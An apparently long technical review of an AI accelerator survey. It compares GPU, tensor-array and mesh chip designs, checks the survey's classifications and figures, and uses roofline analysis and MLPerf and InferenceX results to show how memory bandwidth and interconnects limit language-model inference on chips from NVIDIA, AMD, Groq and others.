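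Slides for a workshop by Groq (2023) give the timing of a whole multiplication. In int8, an array takes 20 cycles to load its weights and 20 more to produce its first result, and after that it can finish one input per cycle. Multiplying 1,000 inputs of 320 numbers each by a 320-by-320 matrix would therefore take

20 + 20 + 999 = 1,039 cycles

or about 1.15 microseconds at 900 MHz, the clock speed that Abts and colleagues give. A single input would take 40 cycles, half of them for loading the weights.

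A microcore mesh divides the layer among small processors that each have their own memory and program. One core could hold the weights 2 and 3 and calculate the first output, while its neighbor holds 1 and 4 and calculates the second. The input (1, 2) travels over the network to both. The cores calculate 8 and 9 and send them straight to the cores that hold the next layer. The compiler decides beforehand which core holds which weights and what path the data takes. At run time, each core waits for its data and then follows its own instructions, so neighboring cores can do different things at the same time, unlike the units in a tensor array, which all do the same thing.

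Cerebras uses many simple cores, with 850,000 on the wafer of its CS-2, while Tenstorrent uses fewer and larger ones. Tenstorrent's Wormhole chip has 80 Tensix processors, each with five small cores, for a total of 400. The next chip, Blackhole, has 140 Tensix processors, for a total of 700 small cores. It also has 16 more powerful cores that run the Linux operating system and 52 small ones that manage memory, communication and the system itself.

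### The price of a fixed schedule

Reuther and colleagues describe a trade-off between these designs. In a more specialized architecture, designers can place related calculations closer together, and more of them can run at once. Data travels shorter distances, which saves time and energy, but the chip supports fewer kinds of operation and takes longer to reprogram.

A GPU compiler only has to translate a kernel into instructions. A compiler for a tensor array or a mesh also has to assign the code and weights to particular parts of the chip, and finding a good assignment takes time. Switching models means loading new code and weights before any work can start. The paper finds that the extra effort often makes the program run faster and more efficiently than it would on a GPU.

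*The xPU-athalon* (2026) supports the point about reprogramming. It compared NVIDIA's H100 with machines from Groq and Cerebras and found that programs could take up to 5,000 times as long to compile for the newer designs. At that ratio, a program that compiles in one second for the GPU would take 83 minutes. A company that serves the same model for weeks can accept this because it compiles the model once, but a researcher who changes the code several times a day would spend most of the day waiting.

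The evidence on speed is more mixed. In the same study, Groq's hardware was up to 300 times as fast as the H100 on individual operations, but its lead appeared mainly at small scale, not when the work was spread over many chips. A GPU can take longer to start a very small operation than to carry it out, so the 300-fold figure is a poor guide to a whole model's speed. Cerebras's hardware used much less energy for communication than either competitor's because more of the data can stay on its large wafer. Reuther and colleagues expect this kind of saving when data travels shorter distances.

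Specialized chips also carry the risk that models will change. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists reduced flexibility for rapidly evolving model designs among the limitations of Groq's approach. If a new model uses an unusual kind of layer, a GPU owner can write a new kernel for it, but the layer may run badly or not at all on a more specialized chip.

NVIDIA now sells both kinds of hardware. It licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Its Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 compiler-scheduled chips that works alongside its Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA uses the GPUs for training and for processing long prompts. When a model generates its answer, the GPUs relate each new piece of text to everything before it, and the Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which multiply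 by stored weights. This division roughly follows the trade-off in the 2025 paper, because the more regular work goes to the chips that need a fixed schedule. But NVIDIA uses GPUs for the rest partly because they have more memory, not only because they are more flexible.

### Groq's old manufacturing process

In the 2025 paper, Reuther and colleagues use Groq's first chip as their main example of what a good architecture can achieve. They write that Groq manufactures it on a 12-nanometer process and that it often outperforms accelerators with smaller circuits. Abts and colleagues, who designed the chip, say the process is 14 nanometers, which is older. If the performance claim is right, that would make the achievement slightly greater than the paper suggests.

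The paper cites no benchmark for the claim, and the survey's 2021 data contradict it for total speed. On ResNet-50, NVIDIA's 7-nanometer A100 processed 75% more images per second than Groq's card. Per watt of peak power, the A100 processed 95 images per second and Groq's card processed 72.

Groq does much better on response time. Abts and colleagues report that the chip processes 20,400 images per second when it receives them one at a time, or 49 microseconds per image. They say this is about four times the speed of modern GPUs and other accelerators. A GPU usually reaches its highest speed by processing many images together, which makes each image wait for the others.

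Groq has a similar advantage in running language models, but it needs many chips to achieve it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Groq generates about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times the H100's speed. About 576 Groq chips have to share a model with 70 billion weights to reach that speed, because each chip holds so little data. *RPU* (2026) also estimates that a model of this size needs hundreds of Groq chips, or four of Cerebras's wafers. The claim that Groq often beats newer chips is therefore fair for response time, but not for the work done per chip or per watt in the image test.

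The survey's peak for Groq is also somewhat generous. At 900 MHz, the four arrays reach

409,600 × 2 × 0.9 billion = 737 trillion operations per second

which is 10% below the figure in the survey.

Reuther and colleagues say that Groq's performance supports the findings of Davies and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Defying Moore*. That study didn't test Groq's chip. It asked how much a newer manufacturing process helps, and whether a better architecture could make up for an older one. Davies and Sankaralingam divide a program's running time into shares limited by memory bandwidth (r_bw), arithmetic (r_c) and delays (r_l). Each share has its own speedup s, and the speedup of the whole program is

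1 ÷ (r_bw ÷ s_bw + r_c ÷ s_c + r_l ÷ s_l)

They estimate that moving from 12 to 3 nanometers makes arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast. They assume no change in memory bandwidth, since designers can use fast memory with an older process too. For large language models, they attribute 64% of the time to arithmetic and 10% to delays, which leaves 26% for memory. If delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, one of the cases their model allows, the result is

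1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

Three generations of better transistors would make the program only 2.9 times as fast, because it would then spend most of its time waiting for memory.

A gap of 2.9 is small enough that a better design could close at least part of it. Davies and Sankaralingam simulated a 12-nanometer chip called Galileo. A 2,048-core version with about the same peak speed as the A100 was 2.5 times as fast at inference and seven times as efficient. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, though it was slower than the H100 at training the language model BERT.

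These results make the general argument plausible, but they compare a simulated chip with GPUs that people can buy and program. The study names software as a major obstacle for new architectures. Galileo also has caches and a mesh of programmable cores, both of which Groq's designers avoided, so its results are weak evidence about Groq.

### Chips that fit two classes

The 2025 paper names NVIDIA's tensor cores as an example of a tensor array, but its table labels every NVIDIA product a GPU. All of these products contain tensor cores, which Davies and Sankaralingam describe as systolic engines, like the arrays in a TPU but much smaller.

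In the H100, each multiprocessor has four tensor cores as well as its 128 ordinary fp32 units. With 132 working multiprocessors and a clock of 1.98 GHz, the ordinary units reach

132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98 billion = 67 trillion operations per second

The survey lists the H100's peak tensor-core speed in fp16, 1,000 trillion operations per second, which is about 15 times as much. The H100's position on the chart therefore reflects the speed of its tensor arrays, even though the table lists it as a GPU.

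The label still makes sense if the classes mainly describe how a chip is controlled. An H100 schedules threads onto its tensor cores at run time, while a TPU follows a schedule set by the compiler. This difference affects how long programmers wait for new code, which the comparison is partly meant to show. It is less useful to a buyer for judging arithmetic speed or efficiency, because both chips do most of their multiplications in similar units.

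The border between tensor arrays and meshes is also unclear. The table labels the Corsair card from the startup d-Matrix "manycore", the survey's term for a microcore mesh. Corsair has 2,048 cores, but each is an array that does its arithmetic inside the memory, and its 64-by-64 size is well within the paper's range for tensor arrays. The Raptor chip from the Taiwanese startup Neuchips is labeled "tensor", but it has ten matrix engines, and the comparison allows a tensor array at most four cores.

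Tenstorrent's Wormhole is similar. The company advertises a peak of 466 trillion fp8 operations per second for the card. To reach that rate on their own at about 1 GHz, the small cores would each have to do several hundred operations per cycle, which is impossible with the one to four arithmetic units the paper gives for this class. A separate matrix unit in each Tensix processor does most of the multiplying, and the small cores mainly direct it and move data. Wormhole is therefore closer to a mesh of small tensor arrays than to the mesh of simple cores in the paper's definition.

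### What happened to "dataflow"

The new classes replace a much broader label. In the 2021 table, Reuther and colleagues labelled 44 of the 80 rows "dataflow", meaning that software plans the processor's work in advance. That description fit both Google's TPUs, which have a few large arrays, and Cerebras's wafers, which have hundreds of thousands of cores.

Of the 44 entries, 33 are still in the 2025 table.

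| Label in 2025 | Former "dataflow" entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 18 | Google's TPUs, Groq, Habana's Goya |
| Manycore | 13 | Cerebras, Graphcore, Huawei's Ascend |
| GPU | 1 | Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 |
| Analog | 1 | AIStorm |
| No longer listed | 11 | Cornami, Microsoft's Brainwave |

Most of the changes are improvements, because a reader can now tell the large arrays from the meshes. The GPU label for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 is harder to understand. The Cloud AI 100 has up to 16 cores, each with a large matrix unit, and it runs networks that a compiler has prepared in advance. It falls between a tensor array and a mesh by the paper's own definitions, and the paper gives no reason for calling it a GPU. Anyone who uses these labels to compare GPUs with other designs would count one of the survey's more efficient inference cards as a GPU.

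Another doubtful label dates from before the change. The survey labeled the CloudBlazer T10, from the Chinese company Enflame, a "CPU" in 2021 and still did in 2025, although the 2021 paper describes it as a card for training neural networks in data centers. Outside the papers, the old term "dataflow" was still in use in October 2026, when Wahl listed dataflow accelerators among the five forms of AI hardware, with CPUs, GPUs, ASICs and FPGAs.

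### Who makes the 127 accelerators

The 2025 table has 127 rows from 49 companies, counting Intel's subsidiaries as Intel. Of these rows, 63 are for cards, 44 for chips and 20 for systems. The next table gives the number of rows and companies in each class. Intel and Tesla appear in more than one class, so the company counts add up to more than 49.

| Label | Rows | Companies | United States | China | Other countries |
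|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 46 | 7 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Manycore | 42 | 24 | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| Tensor | 31 | 16 | 21 | 2 | 8 |
| Analog | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CPU | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FPGA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 127 | 49 | 89 | 15 | 23 |

No row is labeled as a vector engine or an ASIC, so only five of the seven classes appear. The comparison leaves out "Analog," an additional label.

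American products make up 70% of the table. Israel ranks third, after China, with 7 rows, followed by the United Kingdom with 5, France and Japan with 3 each, South Korea with 2, and the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan with one each. The Israeli total depends on how the team assigns countries, because five of the seven rows are for products from Habana and Mobileye, which the table lists under Intel.

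NVIDIA has 29 rows, nearly a quarter of the total. Google has 10, Intel 8 and AMD 6. NVIDIA's count is high partly because the survey gives each version of a product its own row, so row counts don't measure sales or the number of separate designs. Nine of NVIDIA's rows list products that use the same Hopper generation of GPU, including three versions of the H100 and three models that NVIDIA slowed down to meet US export rules.

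The paper also gets the name of NVIDIA's newest generation wrong, calling the B100 and B200 "Broadwell" instead of "Blackwell" in both the table and the text. Broadwell was a generation of Intel CPUs from the mid-2010s. The product numbers are right, so the mistake is unlikely to mislead anyone who looks up a particular card, but a search of the paper for "Blackwell" finds almost nothing.

Reuther and colleagues were "pleasantly surprised" by the variety of designs they found when they reclassified the accelerators. This variety is clearer when counting companies instead of rows. GPUs have the most rows, with 46, but they come from only seven companies, and 29 of the rows are NVIDIA's. Microcore meshes come from 24 companies, about half of those in the table, and tensor arrays come from 16.

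## 2025 to 2026: what the chart leaves out for language models

The classes in the 2025 paper differ largely in how they move data, but the survey's chart shows only peak speed and peak power. Leaving out data movement matters most for language models. Reuther and colleagues write in that paper that earlier networks mainly multiplied matrices by matrices, while generative models rely more on multiplying matrices by vectors, which takes high memory bandwidth. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, calls data movement "the dominant bottleneck" for large models.

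A language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the accelerator multiplies a vector (a single column of numbers) by every weight matrix it needs. When serving one user, it fetches each weight from memory and uses it in only one multiply-add. An image network reuses its weights many times within a single picture, so the accelerator's arithmetic units spend less time waiting for weights.

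### The roofline model

The 2025 paper cites a simple way to estimate the effect, the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read per second, and arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the program does for each byte. On a graph of speed against intensity, the maximum speed slopes upward and then levels off at the processor's peak, like a roof.

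NVIDIA's B200 has a peak of 4,500 TOPS in 8-bit formats and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Suppose it runs Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each. To generate one token for one user, the card reads 70 billion bytes and does two operations with each, so the intensity is 2:

8 trillion bytes per second × 2 = 16 TOPS

That is 0.4% of the peak. Reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 114 tokens per second. Doubling the card's memory bandwidth would double that limit, but doubling its peak speed would not raise it.

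Serving many users together raises the limit, because the card can read each weight once and use it for everyone. With 64 users, the intensity is 128 and the limit is 1,024 TOPS, or 23% of the peak. The limit reaches the peak at 4,500 ÷ 8 = 563 operations per byte, which takes 282 users.

The card can't reach that point with long conversations. The model keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, and rereads it for each new token. Users can share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token in an 8-bit format, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. After loading the weights, a B200 with 180 gigabytes of memory has room for 83 such conversations.

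| Users served together | Limit from weights alone (TOPS) | Share of peak | Limit with 8,000-token caches (TOPS) | Share of peak | Tokens per second for each user, with caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.4% | 18 | 0.4% | 112 |
| 8 | 128 | 2.8% | 128 | 2.8% | 99 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 23% | 536 | 12% | 52 |
| 83 | 1,328 | 30% | 598 | 13% | 45 |
| 282 | 4,500 | 100% | does not fit | – | – |

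The columns with caches include the extra arithmetic for processing the caches. All the figures are upper limits, and real software runs slower. Longer conversations lower the limit further. At 88,000 tokens, a typical length for AI coding agents, the card has room for seven users and can reach less than 3% of its peak.

Peak speed matters much more when the model reads a prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens uses each weight 8,000 times, which gives far more than the 563 operations per byte that the card needs. At full speed, the B200 would take about a quarter of a second to read that prompt. Training also handles many tokens at once, so the survey's chart is a better guide to training and prompt processing than to writing answers, although the survey focuses on inference.

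Published results suggest similarly low shares of the peak. In the MLPerf round of April 2026, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists 288 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for that run, or about 8,700 tokens per second for each GPU. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which takes 74 billion operations at two per weight. Each GPU therefore did about 640 trillion operations per second, roughly 4% of its fp4 peak of about 15,000 TOPS. This doesn't count the work on the prompts. By comparison, the A100 reached 49% on ResNet-50 in the recounted 2021 figures.

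The limit can also reverse the order of two chips. NVIDIA designed the H20, which is in the 2025 table, to comply with US export rules. Its peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 15% of the H100's, so by that measure it belongs far below the H100 on the chart. But its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it could generate tokens about 20% faster for a single user.

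Memory capacity also affects throughput. In *InferenceX*, an AI hardware benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA's GB300 racks delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 racks on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer GPUs have 288 gigabytes of memory each instead of 192, and their fp4 peak is about 1.5 times as high. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the extra memory, which made room for a more efficient way of dividing up the model.

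### Links between chips

DeepSeek-R1 does not fit on one B200 even in a 4-bit format, so it has to run across several GPUs, and their speed then depends on the links between them. The survey leaves these links out because it plots only single machines.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, shows how much the links between GPUs can matter. An ordinary server joins eight GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, and larger groups need slower InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference* describes how the rack connects all 72 GPUs by NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction for each GPU. The GPUs are nearly the same as the B200s in ordinary servers, with peak performance about 10% higher.

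*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the rack and the server on DeepSeek models. At 60 tokens per second per user, a GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in the server. The two GPUs' peak speeds would put them at nearly the same height on the survey's chart. The 2025 table lists the B200 and an eight-GPU server, but not the rack.

The gain comes from the model's structure. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a token uses only eight of them in each of these layers. Suppose every GPU handles 64 users.

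With 8 GPUs: 8 × 64 × 8 ÷ 256 = 16 tokens per expert

With 32 GPUs: 32 × 64 × 8 ÷ 256 = 64 tokens per expert

In the larger group, each GPU stores a quarter as many experts and does four times as many calculations with each weight it reads. In roofline terms, spreading the experts over more GPUs raises arithmetic intensity.

Spreading the experts across GPUs creates heavy traffic between them, because every token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back in each layer. The model represents a token by 7,168 numbers. Sending them to eight experts in 8 bits and returning the results in 16 bits takes 172 kilobytes, and 58 layers bring the total to about 10 megabytes per token. A GPU serving 64 users has to send about 640 megabytes for every round of tokens. That takes 0.7 milliseconds at 900 gigabytes per second. Over a typical 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 gigabytes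 per second, it takes 13 milliseconds. A user who receives 60 tokens per second gets one every 17 milliseconds, so transfers over the slower network would take up most of that time. Real software sends less data and overlaps the transfers with arithmetic, which narrows the difference.

The rack's lead varies widely between tests. On DeepSeek-R1, Patel and colleagues found almost no advantage at 130 tokens per second per user, because at that speed the GPUs serve so few users at once that eight can handle the work. A separate SemiAnalysis comparison on the same model found the largest gap, 4.4-fold, at 125 tokens per second. The two results seem to conflict, unless the software, number format or prompt length differed. On Kimi K2.5, the rack's highest throughput was 12,587 tokens per second per GPU, against 4,021 for the B200. On MiniMax M3, ordinary servers beat the racks because the software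 that distributes requests had become the bottleneck.

Links matter for training too. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs cut the training time in a DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four, 97% of a perfect fourfold speedup. With slow links, the GPUs would have spent more of that time waiting for data from each other.

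### The case for peak figures

Reuther and colleagues have good reason to keep peak speed and peak power. Makers publish both figures for most devices, from milliwatt speech chips to servers that draw many kilowatts, and the figures separate the devices by use. No single benchmark could do this, because a chip that detects wake words can't store a large language model, and a wake-word test would be little use for judging a data center GPU.

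Sorting also tolerates large errors, like those in the Cerebras estimates. Someone choosing a processor for a small drone first needs to rule out processors that draw too much power or are far too slow. Even a device that delivers a tenth of its peak performance usually stays in the right group.

The argument is much weaker within the two data center groups. Buyers there often choose between devices with similar peak speeds, while memory and links can change the delivered speed by a factor of three or more. Makers usually publish memory bandwidth and capacity next to the peak speed, so the team could chart memory bandwidth for these two groups and still use only public figures.

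### MLPerf, InferenceX and Epoch AI

Three other sources fill some of the gaps, but none covers the survey's whole range.

| Source | What it records | Where the figures come from | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey | Peak speed and peak power | Public specifications and reports | Memory, links and delivered speed |
| MLPerf Inference | Speed on fixed models at a set accuracy | Companies' own test runs | Devices whose makers don't enter |
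| InferenceX | Tokens per second at different speeds per user, cost and energy | SemiAnalysis's tests | Small devices and most designs other than GPUs |
| Epoch AI's database | Specifications, including memory bandwidth | Published figures | Delivered speed and most small devices |

The latest MLPerf Inference round, version 6.1, came out on September 16, 2026. A record 30 organizations took part, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Companies tune and test their own systems under rules set by MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf. Results are best compared within the "closed" division, where everyone uses the same model. The round added a test of a coding agent on small local machines and a test that times a complete document search, from finding the relevant passages to writing the answer. The announcement gave no prices or energy figures.

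The results cover chips and links, but can be hard to compare. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs was the fastest on DeepSeek-R1, while NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 entries used 288 GPUs. AMD had almost 1.8 times as many GPUs, so its lead is little indication of which GPU is faster. NVIDIA's GB300 led on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among systems of 8 and 72 GPUs. Intel entered a graphics card and the only CPU tested without an accelerator.

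Companies choose which tests to enter. In the previous round, in April, AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, and Google left out its current TPU, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The survey still lists that TPU because a chip needs only published figures to be included. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for very small chips, MLPerf Tiny, with tasks such as recognizing spoken keywords. Its results can't be compared directly with those for language models.

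MLCommons has also started MLPerf Endpoints, which reports a curve instead of a single speed. The curve plots a system's total tokens per second against the speed each user gets, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*. Serving more users at once raises the total but slows each answer. The cloud company CoreWeave reported 6,496 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 with 16,384 requests running at once on 68 GPUs, so each request received about 27 tokens per second.

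Some Endpoints results include power, which makes it possible to calculate energy per token. Koparkar gives figures for Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second. A GB300 system drew 60 kilowatts, and a system with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin GPUs drew 100.9 in a provisional result:

GB300: 60,000 W ÷ 2,210 tokens per second = 27 joules per token

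Vera Rubin: 100,890 W ÷ 41,414 tokens per second = 2.4 joules per token

The gap is elevenfold at this speed but could be quite different at another. The GB300 system handled only 48 requests on 48 GPUs, so it could hardly reuse its weights, while the Vera Rubin system handled 1,024 requests on 32 GPUs.

InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched as InferenceMAX, also reports curves. It reruns its tests as software changes, and a full run in February 2026 used nearly 1,000 GPUs. Patel and colleagues thank NVIDIA for access to its hardware, and engineers at NVIDIA and AMD for helping to tune the software. The benchmark therefore depends on the companies it compares, but its code is open, so outsiders can check the results.

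AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, replays real coding-agent sessions. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the median request in the DeepSeek V4 runs had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Such long inputs put far more strain on memory than the short prompts in many older tests.

The benchmark covers few designs. In September 2026 its index had pages for nine products, six from NVIDIA and three from AMD, all GPUs. SemiAnalysis had also published an article about Google's TPUs by then. Groq and Cerebras, both in the survey, had no pages in the index.

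Like the survey, Epoch AI's hardware database contains published specifications rather than benchmark results. It lists peak speeds in several number formats, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, so a reader can work out roofline limits, which the survey's chart doesn't allow. But the database mostly covers hardware for large models, so someone looking for a chip for a camera or a hearing aid will find more in the survey.

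### When the chip with the higher peak is slower

AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 are both in the 2025 table. The MI355X has the higher peak speed, but the B200 is faster in some measured tests. AMD gives the MI355X's fp4 peak as about 10,000 TOPS, and NVIDIA gives the B200's as about 9,000 when it can't skip zeros. SemiAnalysis compared both cards with the B300, and its figures imply a similar gap of about 8%. The MI355X also has more memory, with 288 gigabytes to the B200's 180.

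But the B200 was clearly faster when Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 in fp4 on groups of linked servers in February 2026. Using a technique that predicts several tokens at once and then checks them, the MI355X only matched a B200 running without it, and only between about 60 and 120 tokens per second for each user. When both cards used the technique and the B200 ran NVIDIA's own software, the MI355X was slower.

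The main reason was software. Operators of large models often use fp4, spread a model's experts over many GPUs, and use separate GPUs to process prompts and generate answers. AMD's software handled some of these methods well individually but lost much of the benefit when it combined them. In fp8 the two cards were close, and the MI355X was slightly ahead at some speeds. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), a reply to a chart NVIDIA made from InferenceX data, objects to comparisons that mix different settings and argues that the MI355X often equals or beats the GB300 rack when both run in the same mode.

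Measured rankings can also change quickly. Before August 21, 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro when the B200 ran vLLM, a widely used open-source program. Updates to vLLM then put the B200 ahead within a week, SemiAnalysis reports. Earlier, AMD had started with software that barely worked and raised the MI355X's throughput on the same model from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU in 26 days, while the card's peak speed stayed the same.

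Peak power gives a better hint of the result in this case. AMD rates the MI355X at 1,400 watts, and NVIDIA rates the B200 at 1,000. In fp4, that is about 7 TOPS per watt for the MI355X and 9 for the B200, so the B200 is more efficient by the measure on the survey's diagonals. Patel and colleagues likewise found that NVIDIA's GPUs used much less energy per token in all their tests, based on the power a data center must provide for the hardware.

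## 2025 to 2026: the chips the last paper was waiting for

AMD's MI355X has the highest peak power of any chip or card in the 2025 table, at 1,400 watts, and its successor probably draws more than 2,000 watts. In the summer of 2025, Reuther and colleagues could not plot several devices, including that successor, because the makers had announced them without a peak speed and power. The main ones were NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, AMD's MI430X and MI450X, Baidu's P800 and Huawei's next Ascend chips. Groq had also announced a second generation with smaller circuits. The team was waiting for figures on less prominent devices too, including Horizon Robotics' Journey 5 and 6 for cars and HyperX Logic's Midnight for spacecraft.

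By December 2026 the speeds of most of the large data center chips were public, but power figures were scarcer. The next table gives dense peak speeds, which don't count the gain from skipping zeros. It adds new chips from Microsoft and Amazon and includes the B200 and MI355X for comparison.

| Chip | fp16 (TOPS) | fp8 (TOPS) | fp4 (TOPS) | Peak power (W) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
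| NVIDIA B200, 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 2,300 (press report) | 19.2 |
| AMD MI355X, 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 8 |
| AMD MI455X, 2026 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 | above 2,000 (estimate) | 23.3 |
| Microsoft Maia 200, 2026 | – | 5,000 | 10,000 | 750 | 7 |
| Amazon Trainium3, 2025 | – | 2,520 | – | – | 4.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, 2026 | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | – | 1.6 |

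The paper expected the MI450X in the first half of 2026. AMD released it as the MI455X and gives the launch date as July 23, 2026. AMD intends the MI430X mainly for scientific computing, which needs fast 64-bit arithmetic.

NVIDIA's and AMD's headline figures for fp4 are not comparable. NVIDIA advertises 50,000 TOPS for Rubin in inference, but according to a footnote that figure is sparse, and the dense figure is 35,000. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) repeats AMD's claim that its Helios rack of 72 MI455X GPUs has 15% more computing power than NVIDIA's rack of 72 Rubins. The claim is correct for dense speeds, since the MI455X's 40,300 TOPS is 15% more than Rubin's 35,000, but the MI455X is 19% slower than the 50,000 TOPS NVIDIA advertises.

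Rubin's memory also turned out slower than NVIDIA had planned. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA quietly edited the specifications in the fall of 2026. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, an article in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, gives the size of the cuts. In the 72-GPU rack, memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second for each GPU, and NVLink speed fell from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. Memory bandwidth in the eight-GPU version fell further, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second in total, or about 16 for each GPU.

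The arithmetic speeds did not change, so the cuts would not move Rubin on the survey's chart. But when memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model runs, a single user of the rack gets up to 13% fewer tokens per second than the old specification implied. The cuts also widened AMD's lead in memory bandwidth from 6% to 21%.

### Groq, Google, Amazon and Baidu

Groq's successor chip now belongs to NVIDIA's product line as the Groq 3. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* puts a rack of 256 chips at 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory and 40 petabytes per second. For one chip, that is

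128 GB ÷ 256 = 0.5 GB

40,000 TB/s ÷ 256 = 156 TB/s

The bandwidth is eight times Rubin's, but the whole rack holds less than half of one Rubin's 288 gigabytes. Each chip holds about twice as much as Groq's first one. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need at least 140 of the new chips, compared with about 300 of the old ones.

Google's eighth-generation TPUs are the first to come in different versions, according to Martin, with real-time reasoning and large-scale training among the intended uses. The generation will therefore need more than one point on the chart. The power figures may have to come from outside Google, since the survey took those for its four latest TPU entries from The Next Platform, a trade publication. Values such as 383 and 959 watts look more like estimates than ratings. The survey's speed for the seventh generation, 2,310 TOPS in fp16, is consistent with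 other reporting. Introl's *AI Accelerators Beyond GPUs* (2025) gives 4,614 TOPS, which is the chip's fp8 speed and almost exactly double the fp16 figure.

Introl also reports Trainium3's fp8 speed and 144 gigabytes of memory. Without a power figure, the survey team would have to guess, as it did for Amazon's first Inferentia.

Baidu said in April 2025 it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800 chips. It gave the size of the models the cluster could train, which is not enough to work out one chip's speed or power.

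### Placing Rubin and the MI455X on the chart

The survey usually plots int8 or fp16, because most accelerators do inference best in one of those formats. Rubin is an exception. NVIDIA's June 2026 specifications for its eight-GPU platforms list only 250 TOPS in int8 for the chip, less than the A100 reached in 2020. NVIDIA has used the space on the chip for shorter floating-point formats, a change that began with Blackwell Ultra. The specifications don't list the power of a single Rubin, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2,300 watts, and the survey accepts the trade press as a source.

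| Format | B200, dense (million GOPS) | B200 (TOPS per watt) | Rubin, dense (million GOPS) | Rubin (TOPS per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| fp16 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 | 1.7 |
| fp8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| fp4 | 9 | 9 | 35 | 15 |

Rubin's height on the chart could differ by a factor of 140 depending on the format. The team would presumably choose fp16:

4,000,000 GOPS ÷ 2,300 W = 1,740 GOPS per watt

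That puts Rubin a little above the 1 TOPS-per-watt diagonal. But *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* lists the B200 at 4.5 million GOPS in fp16, which is a sparse figure. Plotted beside it, Rubin would appear slightly lower and about a third of a decade farther right, suggesting a slower chip that uses more than twice the power. With dense figures for both, Rubin is 1.8 times as fast. It still does less fp16 arithmetic per watt than the B200, so all of its efficiency gain comes from fp8 and fp4.

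Even in fp4, the gain is only 1.7 times. But NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 rack, which uses nearly the same GPU as the B200. Most of that improvement would have to come from memory, links and software, and from testing at a speed per user that suits the new rack. The elevenfold gap in energy per token in the MLPerf Endpoints results suggests that the claim could be true at some speeds.

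The eight-GPU server is easier to plot because NVIDIA gives its power. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists about 24 kilowatts, so the point is at

8 × 4,000,000 = 32,000,000 GOPS

32,000,000 ÷ 24,000 = 1,333 GOPS per watt

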